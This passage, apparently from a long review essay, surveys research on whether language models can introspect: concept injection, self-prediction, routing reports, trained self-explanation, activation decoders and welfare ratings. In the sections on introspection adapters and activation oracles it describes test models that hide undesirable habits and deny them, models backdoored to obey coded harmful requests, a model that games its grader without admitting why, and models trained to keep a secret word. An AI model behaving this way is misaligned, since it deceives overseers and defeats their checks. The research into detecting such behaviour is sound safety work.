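A null result could mean that the test is too crude, so Ferrara also ran it on a model trained to make this kind of report. That model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, even though the alterations were not ones used in its training. He also trained linear probes on the activations of two of the untrained models, and these detected the alterations with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy. Probes in later layers, up to and including the last one before the model answered, made no errors on new cases. The activations therefore contained information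 about the alterations, though this doesn't show that the models could have reported them without training.

Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer to "did anything change?" on every run that Ferrara could score, but it stated lower confidence in that answer when he had altered its computation. Its stated confidence therefore carried some information about the alteration, separating altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

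Ferrara tested models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, the range in which Zou and colleagues found that models could locate injections well above chance. The two results are compatible because Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts to make the models succeed, whereas Ferrara's alterations weren't selected for how well the models could report them. Zou and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence on whether a small model can ever report a change to its activations, while Ferrara's is the better guide to what happens when someone asks an ordinary model about an ordinary question. Ferrara's result doesn't establish what much larger models can do.

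### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can also test self-knowledge without altering anything by asking a model to predict its own behaviour. In 2024 Binder and others trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first model's responses. If the training examples contained all the relevant information, the second model should have done equally well. The first model predicted itself better, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access, meaning it could learn something about itself that the other model could not.

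Binder and others noted that a model could pass this test by simulating itself. Suppose the porter asks the corridor robot which way it would go if the 20-metre corridor were wet. The robot could run its planner on that case, see that the planner picks the 22-metre corridor, and report this. It would be right every time, unlike the porter, who has only the log. But it would learn nothing about why it takes the longer corridor, and its self-model could still contain the rule that it always takes the shorter one. In the same way, a language model might work out the answer it would give and then report the property the experimenter asks about, such as the second word. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but say it needs no second-order computation, since the model only answers the question and examines the result.

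Siyuan Song and others have questioned whether a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from access to its own states. As Lindsey summarises their argument, models predict other models better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. A twin might guess your answers better than a stranger would, without access to your thoughts. Song and others found that models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would lead one to expect. Lindsey thinks a model does benefit from drawing on its own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require any explicit awareness of how it processes things.

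*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) reports that Song, Hu and Mahowald found no privileged access when they asked models about their knowledge of language in 2025. Language is a natural place to look for self-knowledge because these models are so good at it. In another 2025 paper, Song and others proposed a stricter standard, that a model's self-report should be more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. Self-simulation would have trouble meeting either this standard or Li's definition, because an outsider could run a copy of the model.

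### Answers already in the prompt

The outsider doesn't even need a copy of the model if the answer is in the prompt. Singh and colleagues found this problem in an experiment by Ji-An and others, which used sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved". Ji-An and others trained a linear probe to read from a model's activations whether a sentence described something wrong. They divided the sentences into two groups by the probe's readings, showed the model examples labelled by group, and asked it to label new sentences. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, they took its success as a sign that it could monitor those activations.

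But anyone could tell from the sentences alone that one group was about bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the right and wrong labels before training the probe. The probe still picked out a definite pattern in the activations, but the pattern had no particular meaning. The model's accuracy at predicting the groups fell almost to the accuracy of always choosing the more common one.

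Ji-An and others had also formed groups without a probe, using the directions in which the activations varied most. For these groups, Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the input representations, the numbers the network assigns to each word before processing the words in context. This probe predicted the groups at least as well as the model did, although it had no access to the layer that the labels came from.

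They repeated this with a test by Steinmetz Yalon and others, in which a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for instance by asserting that a writer who worked in Paris had worked in London. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each city and sorted the results into three levels, and the model had to predict the level. The probe saw only the input representations of two names, such as the two cities, and none of the rest of the prompt:

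| Strength to predict | Llama 3 70B | Probe for Llama | Gemma 3 27B | Probe for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 46% | 49% | 48% | 55% |
| The answer in the prompt | 54% | 57% | 42% | 48% |

The probe learned from 450 examples, while the model had only 30 in its prompt, so the model might have done better with more. Even so, the probe shows that the names alone contain enough information for a score like the model's, perhaps because facts about famous things are more firmly fixed in models. The model's score therefore can't show that it consulted its activations.

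These results don't rule out that the model used its activations, even though it could have used the names. Singh and colleagues say that a better-designed version of these tests could demonstrate privileged access. Their criticism doesn't apply to concept injection, where the prompt contains no information about whether there was an injection.

### Training a model to report its routing

Language models learn from text, which contains no information about what happens inside a particular network as it reads. Geiping argues that models could learn to report these internal events if someone gave them the feedback. He compares this ability to proprioception, the sense that tells you where your arm is with your eyes closed. Other people can check a report about an arm by looking at it, but they can't do this for a feeling, so Geiping restricts himself to internal states that an engineer can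 read off exactly.

Geiping's main example comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. After an ordinary exchange, Geiping asks the model something like "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the token 'cat'?" and trains it on the correct answer. Training changes which experts the router chooses, so he reads the answers from the network again at each step. Stored answers would soon be out of date, and the model would learn to guess from the text instead.

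Geiping compared the trained model with a simple lookup table, which gives the most common answer for that token, layer and type of question. These are some of the results for a model with 32 experts in each of these layers:

| Question about a token | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert did the router rank highest? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| What was the likeliest next token, other than the one that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
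| How uncertain was the prediction of the next token? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| At which layer did the prediction settle? | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| What share of the work did the leading expert get? | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The model learned some of these well and others hardly at all. When Geiping trained it only on the first question, it was right 70.5 per cent of the time, and still 62.5 per cent of the time on the cases where the lookup table was wrong. It could also answer questions about its previous answers, such as which expert had handled a word in one of its reports about experts.

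The model does much better than a table of typical answers, but it might still be inferring the expert from the meaning of the text. One of Geiping's tests bears on this. Sometimes two experts are almost tied, and tiny rounding differences determine which one the router prefers. These differences depend on whether the computer processes a text alone or alongside others, so the same text can lead to either expert, and only the internal state can reveal which. The trained models usually named one of the two experts, but could only guess which one the router preferred.

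Geiping also forced the router to make different choices. The models still reported the expert more often than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a completely random one, which they couldn't have inferred from the text. By his definition, a natural change in the state should change the report even when the text stays the same. The models clearly learned something about their routing, but these two tests suggest that they weren't reading the router's actual decision.

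### States that can be put into words

An untrained model can sometimes name an injected word but cannot know an expert's number, so some internal states must be easier to report than others. In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and others, including Lindsey, published a study of which representations a language model can put into words, and concluded that these form a "global workspace". The name comes from a psychological theory in which many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and a person becomes conscious of information when it is available to all of them.

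If Gurnee and others are right, asking a model about itself will work better for some causes of its behaviour than for others. A concept in the workspace could influence both the model's answer and its report. A state that never enters the workspace could influence the answer, but the model couldn't report it even if asked better questions. The corridor robot's wet-floor signal is similar, because it acts before the robot's logger runs.

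A model that can put a concept into words won't necessarily do so. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for aquariums became stronger in the middle of the network, and in Opus 4.1 it had faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. When he told the models not to think about aquariums, the pattern was weaker but usually still above its normal level.

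### What these results show

A model could detect that something has changed, identify what has changed, know more about itself than an outsider could, or explain how it reached an answer. The studies offer very different amounts of evidence for each:

| Study | Detection | Identification | Privileged access | Account of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Yes, sometimes | Yes, on about a fifth of trials | Yes, since the text doesn't reveal the injection | No |
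| Zou and colleagues | Yes, for selected concepts | Position only | Yes, for the same reason | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes, but confused with odd prompts | Not the main question | None shown by tests with labels | No |
| Ferrara | None without training | None | None | No |
| Binder and others | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, after training | No |
| Song and others | Not tested | Not tested | None found | No |
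| Geiping | Not tested | Yes, after training | Unclear | No |

The evidence is strongest for detection. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found that models can notice an injection without being able to identify it, and often guess common words instead. Lindsey's strict scoring counts a trial only if the model names the concept, so his 20 per cent success rate is evidence of both detection and identification.

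The last column matters most for a faithful self-model, and it is empty for these studies. A model that outputs "I notice a thought about dust" is describing one state at one moment. To explain a decision, it would have to report which states led to the decision and how, as the corridor robot would by reporting that it added 4 points for a wet floor. A model can detect a representation of "bread" without detecting why it is there, and Lindsey's models made up a reason.

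Laine and others came closer to testing this in 2024, when they gave models situations where two rules applied equally well and asked them to predict which one they would follow. According to Lindsey, every model tested did only slightly better than chance, although several could predict their own answers to other questions fairly well. Models have since done much better at reporting how much weight they give different factors when choosing, but in those experiments the researchers had first trained the models to have those preferences.

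## Can training make self-reports more faithful?

When Morris and colleagues studied people choosing homes, they had to calculate afterwards how much weight each person had given to traffic or a good kitchen. With a language model, a researcher can choose the weights first and train the model to follow them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

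### Weights chosen in advance

They invented 100 tasks, each with a different character choosing between two things of the same kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in a task always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always picked the option with the higher score:

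score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the option's value for that attribute, converted to a common scale. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. Afterwards the researchers gave each model new pairs of options and calculated from its choices which weights it was now using. These had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, without access to those choices, the models were asked how heavily they weighed each attribute.

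The correlation between the weights the fine-tuned models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing what people usually like. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights used.

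The researchers fine-tuned the models a second time, on examples of the question about weights with the correct answers. They trained on half of the characters and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the averages for participants choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' study.

They also tried 100 new tasks for which the models had learned no special preferences, such as choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean. On these tasks, the second round of training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The training therefore did more than help the models recall weights they had learned from examples. But this result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because these preferences came from the models' general knowledge, and an outsider with the same knowledge might have guessed them.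 The models may have learned how to turn ordinary preferences into numbers. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the training improves reports about anything other than weights.

### Reports that come along with a habit

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and others fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risks. The models could then describe this tendency with some accuracy, although the examples never stated it and nothing in the conversation hinted at it.

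Plunkett and colleagues see two possible explanations. The models might have access to their tendency to take risks, or the training that gave them this tendency might also have made them call themselves risk-seeking. In the second case the report would be accurate but ungrounded, like the rule that an engineer typed into the corridor robot's memory.

An experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests how such a report could arise. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to answer 500 ordinary questions with words picked at random from a list of 50. The model also learned to answer "What will my first word likely be?" correctly, although that question was not in its training. The researchers think the model had come to treat the answer to a prompt as the answer to questions about that prompt too, which would require only an association between a prompt and a word.

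Plunkett and colleagues accept that something similar might explain their own results. The correlations can't show whether it does, because they only compare a model's reports with its behavior.

### When accurate reports appear without training on reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the models to test whether choices and reports have a common cause. They used the same kind of task with 100 characters, but with Qwen3 models, whose parameters are public. They kept each original model fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes its behavior. They trained the adapters only on choices.

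They call a report "faithful" if it matches the model's choices. We call such a report accurate. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are also grounded.

All the models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but only the largest eventually gave accurate reports. Early in training, the main 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, while its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, so continued training on choices had made the reports accurate. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, meaning they tended to be the reverse of the truth, and the researchers can't explain why.

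Atkinson and colleagues compared early and late versions of the adapter. They removed its changes one layer after another, starting from either end, and noted where the choices and reports broke down. In the late version this happened five or six layers nearer the input, so the preferences seem to have moved to earlier layers. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it appears early enough. A signal that arrives after those parts have run could still affect the choice but not the report, much as the corridor robot's wet-floor signal affects its choice without reaching the log.

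To test this idea, they trained adapters on only some layers of a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately when they trained all 40 layers. Training just the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more accurate reports. Training only later layers produced reports unrelated to the model's choices or tending to contradict them. The number of trainable parameters therefore can't explain the improvement. This is better evidence than the comparison of early and late versions, because the researchers controlled where the model could store its preferences.

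The delay may occur only in certain models or ways of running them. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. Of the Google Gemma-4 models they also tested, only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, ever combined good choices with accurate reports. Its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor. In the version with accurate reports, the preferences again appeared in earlier layers.

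### Measuring how much choices and reports share

If a report is based on the preference that produces the choice, the same parts of the network should matter for both the report and the choice. Switching off each part in turn would measure its effect on each, but this is slow when there are many parts. Attribution patching estimates these effects from far fewer runs. Atkinson and colleagues applied it to new, very small adapters.

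For each adapter, they turned up its contribution in stages from almost nothing to almost full strength. At each stage they measured how far the model's predictions were from those it made with the adapter fully on, and calculated how sensitive this difference was to each part's contribution. In simplified form, the score of a part *s* is

*a*ₛ = (1/*K*) Σₖ *c*ₛ(*k*) · *g*ₛ(*k*),

where *c*ₛ(*k*) is what the part contributes at stage *k*, *g*ₛ(*k*) is how quickly the difference changes as that contribution grows, and *K* is the number of stages. A strongly negative score means that the part does a lot to bring the predictions into line. The researchers used seven stages and averaged the scores over 50 prompts asking for a choice, then over 50 asking for a report.

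This gives two lists of importance scores for each adapter, one for choosing and one for reporting. The researchers compared the lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose three parts score 4, 1 and 0 for choosing. If they score 4, 0 and 1 for reporting, the similarity is 16/17, or 0.94. If they score 0, 1 and 4 for reporting, it is 1/17, or 0.06.

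The researchers trained 32 pairs of adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. Both adapters in a pair learned from the same data with the same settings, but one was added on top of the early version of the main adapter and the other on top of the late version. Both chose well, but only the one on the late version gave accurate reports.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, layer 38 was the most important for both choices and reports. In the inaccurate models, layer 38 was still the most important for reports, but layer 49 was the most important for choices. The inaccurate models were apparently not producing their reports from the place where the preference that determined their choices was located.

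Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the adapters. They ranked an adapter's parts by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. The inaccurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect. So the parts that mattered for choosing also helped produce the reports.

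However, every accurate model was built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the gap in similarity might reflect some other effect of longer training. In a separate analysis, Atkinson and colleagues used only the early version and compared 100 characters whose preferences it reported with varying accuracy. Similarity and accuracy were still related, but the correlation, which they call "a sign of life", was only 0.197, with an uncertainty range that extended almost to zero.

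The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can tell groups of models apart but can't certify a single model. A model with a low score could still give a correct report by a separate route. The robot that read its own penalty through a faulty connection illustrates why a high score doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

The measure is attractive because it works without anyone reading the reports, which could be in an unknown language. But the researchers could check it only because they knew the truth, in tests on small adapters and preferences calculated by adding five numbers. Nobody knows whether it would work for a report about why a model recommended a medical treatment.

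### Can a model explain itself better than another model can?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to report on their processing more directly. They used existing methods to find correct answers to three kinds of question:

- What does a particular feature inside the model respond to? A good answer might be "city names".
- If a researcher replaces some of the model's activations with those from another input, will the output change, and to what?
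- If someone removes a hint from a multiple-choice question, will the answer change, and to what?

They then trained several explainer models on the answers and kept the model being explained, called the target, unchanged. In the self-explanation condition, the explainer was a fine-tuned copy of the target, so strictly speaking the target wasn't explaining itself.

For the first question, the target was Llama 3.1 8B. One score measures how well the explainer's descriptions of new features match the existing ones. The other tests descriptions of whole activation patterns, which the explainers hadn't seen in training, by how well they predict when those patterns occur. Both are out of 100:

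| Source of the description | New features | Whole activation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained (better version) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target's copy clearly beat Qwen3, and on whole patterns it also beat the much larger Llama. It reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores with only 0.8 per cent of the training examples. But the older Llama 3 8B did just as well as the copy. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's. This fits Song and others' argument that similarity can explain a model's apparent insight into itself, and it means the experiment doesn't demonstrate privileged access.

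For the other two questions, the target was Qwen3 8B. Its copy predicted the exact result of replacing activations 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama. For removing hints, the figures were 83.4 and 58.1 per cent. A close relative of the target might have matched the copy here as well, but neither comparison included one.

The hint result is relevant to the earlier tests of written reasoning, in which models often followed hints without mentioning them. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but it changed in about half. Training largely corrected this underestimate. However, a model could predict correctly by simulating itself with and without the hint, which would reveal that the hint mattered but not how it affected the answer.

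All these answers also contain the errors of the methods that produced them. On one measure, the trained model's feature descriptions scored higher than the descriptions it was trained on. A model can evidently learn to give better explanations than the noisy examples it learns from, but it would probably repeat a systematic error in those examples in its own reports.

### Training that teaches plausible answers

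A model that has seen many correct self-reports may learn what such reports usually contain. Its own reports will then sound convincing whether or not they draw on its internal computation. To detect this, researchers need models whose behaviour differs from anything in the training, because a typical report will be wrong for those models.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as introducing mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make any of these variants describe its own habit. A second stage of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones.

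The main test used 56 models that other researchers had trained to have undesirable habits and to deny them. An automated investigator using the adapter made ten guesses about each model, and at least one guess was right for 59 per cent of the models. The next best method reached 53 per cent. Another test used models that someone had secretly trained to answer harmful requests written in code. In 7 of 9 cases, the adapter revealed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but its output never mentioned the code.

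Another model had learned dozens of tricks for getting high scores from the system that graded its answers. It reported 2 of 52 tricks without the adapter and 16 with it. It never reported that it was trying to get high scores, which was the reason for every trick. The corridor robot's account would be similar if it listed each detour without mentioning that it was avoiding wet floors.

These are impressive results for models so unlike the training examples. But Shenoy and colleagues also report many false alarms. When a model has none of the habits from the training set, the adapter tends to make it claim one anyway. The reports also depend on the mix of training examples. In one comparison, including a group of models with harmless habits reduced the rate of correct reports about harmful habits from an average of 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that the adapter had learned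 to treat harmless answers as more likely. A report that depends on what other models were like is partly a guess from experience.

Some evidence suggests that the adapter also draws on information the model already has. In a smaller model, adding one fixed pattern to the activations in a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. One pattern can't contain descriptions of many different habits, so most of the information must have come from the model.

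Another test is to train a model to report on itself, then change its behaviour. If the reports are grounded, they should change too, without further training in reporting. Binder and others found this in *Looking Inward* (2024), where models trained to predict their own behaviour adjusted their predictions after the researchers changed that behaviour. A model that had memorised a description of itself would have kept making the same predictions.

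### Training that changes the system being modelled

A network learning to predict itself can reduce its errors by making better predictions or by becoming easier to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested whether the second happens. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify pictures of objects or judge whether a film review was positive. Some networks also had to output a prediction of their own activations. Training minimised a combined error,

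*L* = *w*_c *L*_c + (*w*_s / *n*)(*â* − *a*)²,

where *L*_c is the error on the main task, *a* stands for the *n* activations to be predicted, *â* for the predictions, and *w*_c and *w*_s set the importance of the two tasks. Training can reduce the last term by adjusting *â* or *a*. In the extreme case, a network whose activations were always zero would predict them perfectly, but it couldn't recognise any digits.

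The researchers measured complexity in two ways, after removing the self-prediction outputs so that all the networks had the same structure. The first measure was the spread of the parameters in the final layer, because a network with many parameters near zero in effect uses fewer of them. The second was the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively needs for its solution. Networks that predicted themselves were simpler by both measures on all three tasks, and giving self-prediction more importance usually strengthened the effect.

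Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed about the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little for film reviews. But when the researchers weighted self-prediction too heavily, digit networks of the two smallest sizes largely failed to learn the digits.

Learning to model itself can therefore change a network's processing far more than the monitoring rules that could keep an item in Soar's memory. The resulting self-model may still be faithful, but to a simpler network than the one that would have existed without it. This would matter to an inspector who trained a model to explain itself to find out why it had misbehaved before the training. However, the experiment used small networks that predicted raw activations, and it doesn't show that training a large language model to describe itself in words has the same effect.

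Researchers can prevent the problem by keeping the target fixed, as Li and colleagues did, or by checking the model's behaviour again after training, with fresh answers. Sometimes the change might be welcome. Li and colleagues suggest training a model's behaviour to match its explanations when they describe what it ought to do. If the corridor robot claimed to avoid wet floors, its designers could make the claim true by changing the planner. But then the agreement between report and behaviour would no longer be evidence that the robot had known anything about itself.

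### Reading activations with a separate decoder

A researcher can train a second model to read the state of a target model, instead of asking the target about it. In LatentQA (Pan and others, 2024), a decoder receives the target's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on about a million varied examples. Each decoder's prompt contained placeholder symbols followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and the researchers added the target's activations to the decoder's own at the positions of the placeholders.

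The decoder starts as a copy of the target's original model, so this method resembles Li and colleagues' self-explanation. In both, a researcher transfers activations from one model to another. An ordinary self-report instead depends on the model's own processing to put the information into words. Anything that blocks the information during that processing, including training to keep a secret, can make the report less faithful.

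Karvonen and colleagues tested their decoders on models with secrets, including some that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The decoder identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Since the word didn't appear in the text, the decoder couldn't have found it just by reconstructing what the model had read.

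A serious worry on other tasks is that a decoder might recover the input text from the activations and answer from the text alone, as an outside reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that this makes decoders hard to evaluate, and also criticizes the original LatentQA training data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another language model wrote the prompts for the target and the questions and answers about its activations. The decoder was therefore learning what those prompts should have made the target represent, which may differ from what the target did represent.

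To reduce the worry about text, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave the decoder activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Decoders for three public models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so about 35 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the public models answered such questions correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Asking a model directly can work much better than decoding its activations when the model is willing and able to put the information into words.

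Shenoy and colleagues' 56 models allow a more direct comparison because they had learned to deny their habits. The investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter that made the models describe themselves, and at most 44 per cent of the time with any method that read their internal states, including activation oracles. But these scores depend on how well the investigator used each tool, and the adapter's nine other guesses don't count against it.

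Decoders make things up as well. Karvonen and colleagues often saw wrong answers, and because they hadn't trained the decoders to express uncertainty, the decoders usually answered anyway. Even a correct answer, like a linear probe's, doesn't show that the model uses the information. If a decoder reports that a loan model represents an applicant's gender, someone still has to change that representation and see whether the decision changes.

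## What happens when the agent uses its self-model to attribute mental states to itself and to others?

People usually explain their own and other people's actions by what the person wanted, believed or felt, rather than by the steps of a computation. Mental-state attribution means ascribing beliefs, goals, intentions or feelings to oneself or to another agent. An artificial agent with a self-model can do this too, and errors in that model may then cause it to misjudge what it wants or what others want.

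### How a gap becomes a motive

Suppose the 20-metre corridor A is wet, the corridor robot takes the 22-metre corridor B, and the porter asks what it was trying to do. The log entry contains only the two lengths and the choice. The robot could give any of these answers:

| Answer | State attributed | How it compares with the log |
|---|---|---|
| "I took corridor B, and I have no record of why" | None | It matches the log but leaves out the motive |
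| "I thought corridor A was longer" | A false belief | The log contradicts it |
| "I had an errand in corridor B" | A goal | The log neither supports nor contradicts it |
| "I felt like a change" | A feeling | The log neither supports nor contradicts it |
| "I wanted to avoid the wet floor" | A desire | The log neither supports nor contradicts it |

The robot's answer to the porter depends on how its software handles a log entry it can't explain. If the robot reports only what the log contains, it gives no motive. But its designers may have given it a rule that every choice serves some goal, which works well for most behaviour. The robot will then look for a goal that would make the longer corridor worthwhile, and the obvious one is an errand there. Gazzaniga's patient did much the same when he explained his choice of the shovel by saying it was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

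Only the last answer gives the factor that made the difference, although some philosophers would deny that a penalty of 4 points counts as wanting anything. The porter can test this answer against the errand explanation by drying the floor. If the robot had an errand in corridor B, it would still go there, but it goes back to corridor A.

An invented motive can also change what the agent does next. If the robot stores its explanations in the same memory from which its planner reads goals, then on its next trip it may stop in corridor B to carry out the errand. Its explanation would still be false of the trip it was supposed to explain, even though it would be partly true of the next one.

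A gap can even lead an agent to attribute its own action to someone else. If the robot's reflex layer nudges a bed aside without logging it, the robot may later notice that the bed has moved and conclude that a nurse moved it. Bello and Guarini (2010), in *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation*, mention a long-standing view that delusions in schizophrenia arise in a similar way, because a person can't tell that inner speech or imagery came from her own mind and so takes it to come from outside.

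### Colours that the agent can't name

The robot's log never recorded the wet floor, but an agent can also have a fact in its memory that its reasoning can't access. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a small program with this limitation, which Buck Shlegeris wrote. Illusionists hold that consciousness, as people usually conceive of it, is an illusion. They must therefore explain why people judge their experience to be as it seems, and critics complain that they rarely do so in detail.

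The program receives colours as numbers from 0 to 255, with 20 standing for red, and stores them in the order it "experienced" them. To answer a question, it passes information to a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. The prover receives only the sizes of the differences between the numbers, with no information about why the numbers themselves are missing.

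The agent can therefore say whether the first colour it saw was more like the second or the third. If someone asks whether the fourth colour was 20, it answers "I don't know". It judges that each colour has a definite value but can't say what that value is, so it finds its colours ineffable. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested a similar explanation for why people can tell red from green but can't say much about how they differ. In his explanation, the brain discards information as it processes colour, and people have no direct access to what it discarded.

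The agent also judges that another agent could have different colour experiences and still agree with it about how all the colours compare. The colour numbers form a wheel, on which 255 and 0 are one step apart. Suppose three objects produce colours 20, 30 and 200 in one agent, and 120, 130 and 44 in another, so that each number is shifted 100 steps round the wheel. In both agents the first two colours are 10 steps apart, the last two are 86 apart, and the first and last are 76 apart. Since the agents can report only these distances, they could not discover the difference by comparing their reports. Philosophers have long discussed a human version of this, in which tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another.

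The agent's third judgement, which comes from a theory by the philosopher François Kammerer, is that it can be mistaken about the world but never about its own experience. Suppose that you have an illusion of something when it is absent but you are affected exactly as if you perceived it. To have an illusion of an experience, you would then have to be affected exactly as if you were having the experience. But being affected in that way is having the experience, so the experience would have to be both present and absent. The agent reasons correctly, but its certainty rests entirely on a definition that its designers supplied, not on any check of its experience.

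The program shows that limited access to one's own perception is enough to produce some judgements that resemble people's. Such a judgement can be right about the agent's reasoning but misleading about the rest of the agent. For example, the agent can't state the value of its fourth colour, but an engineer could read that value from its memory. The program doesn't show that people reach their judgements in the same way, because Muehlhauser and Shlegeris chose its mechanisms for being able to produce those judgements.

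Muehlhauser doesn't consider it a compelling reply to the critics, and he doesn't think the agent is close to deserving moral concern. He had guessed that in about a fifth of cases, turning a theory into code would clarify how good the theory was. After a few attempts he lowered that estimate and decided not to continue.

The agent reports that it can't name its colours, but it doesn't call its experience inexplicable. A different program, on the website Reducing Suffering, registers light with a wavelength of 662, reports that it sees red and that this feels like something, and adds that why it feels like something "seems completely unexplained". A reader can't tell from the output alone whether this last statement depends on anything the program has found out about itself, because a programmer could have written it in advance.

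### Rating a feeling from 0 to 9

Language models pose this problem on a much larger scale. Researchers sometimes ask them to rate a feeling with a number instead of describing it, and Anthropic has included such ratings in its model welfare assessments. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested what these ratings measure.

Eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. Linear probes were trained to read wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from the models' activations. After every response, the model was asked to rate one of these four states from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was "right now". The question and answer were then removed so that they couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

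The probes seem to have measured something real. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, another model comparing the replies could usually identify which one sounded happier, or more focused. But the ratings often didn't match the probe readings. Over ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the average probe readings fell.

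The ratings agreed better with the probes when the researchers read the probes after asking the question. The figures below show how many standard deviations the rating changes, on average across the eight models, for each standard deviation of change in the probe. The range covers the four states.

| When the researchers read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| During the response before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
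| At the start of the answer to the question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the start of the next ordinary response, with no question | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The question had changed the state. It typically moved the probe reading by about 3 standard deviations, compared with the reading at the same point when the conversation continued without it. A question about the length of the last response moved the reading just as far. Asking a model how it feels is therefore a little like waking someone by asking whether she is asleep. The answer may be true when it is given, but it doesn't describe the state before the question.

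The agreement may be better after the question partly because the researchers took that reading from the same processing step that produces the rating. As they acknowledge, the probe could be picking up the number the model is about to write.

Pushing the activations along a probe's direction also changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings are therefore grounded to some extent, but often in the wrong state. The rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In one Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and 0.10 with the probe for wellbeing, so anyone using that rating to measure wellbeing would mostly have measured interest.

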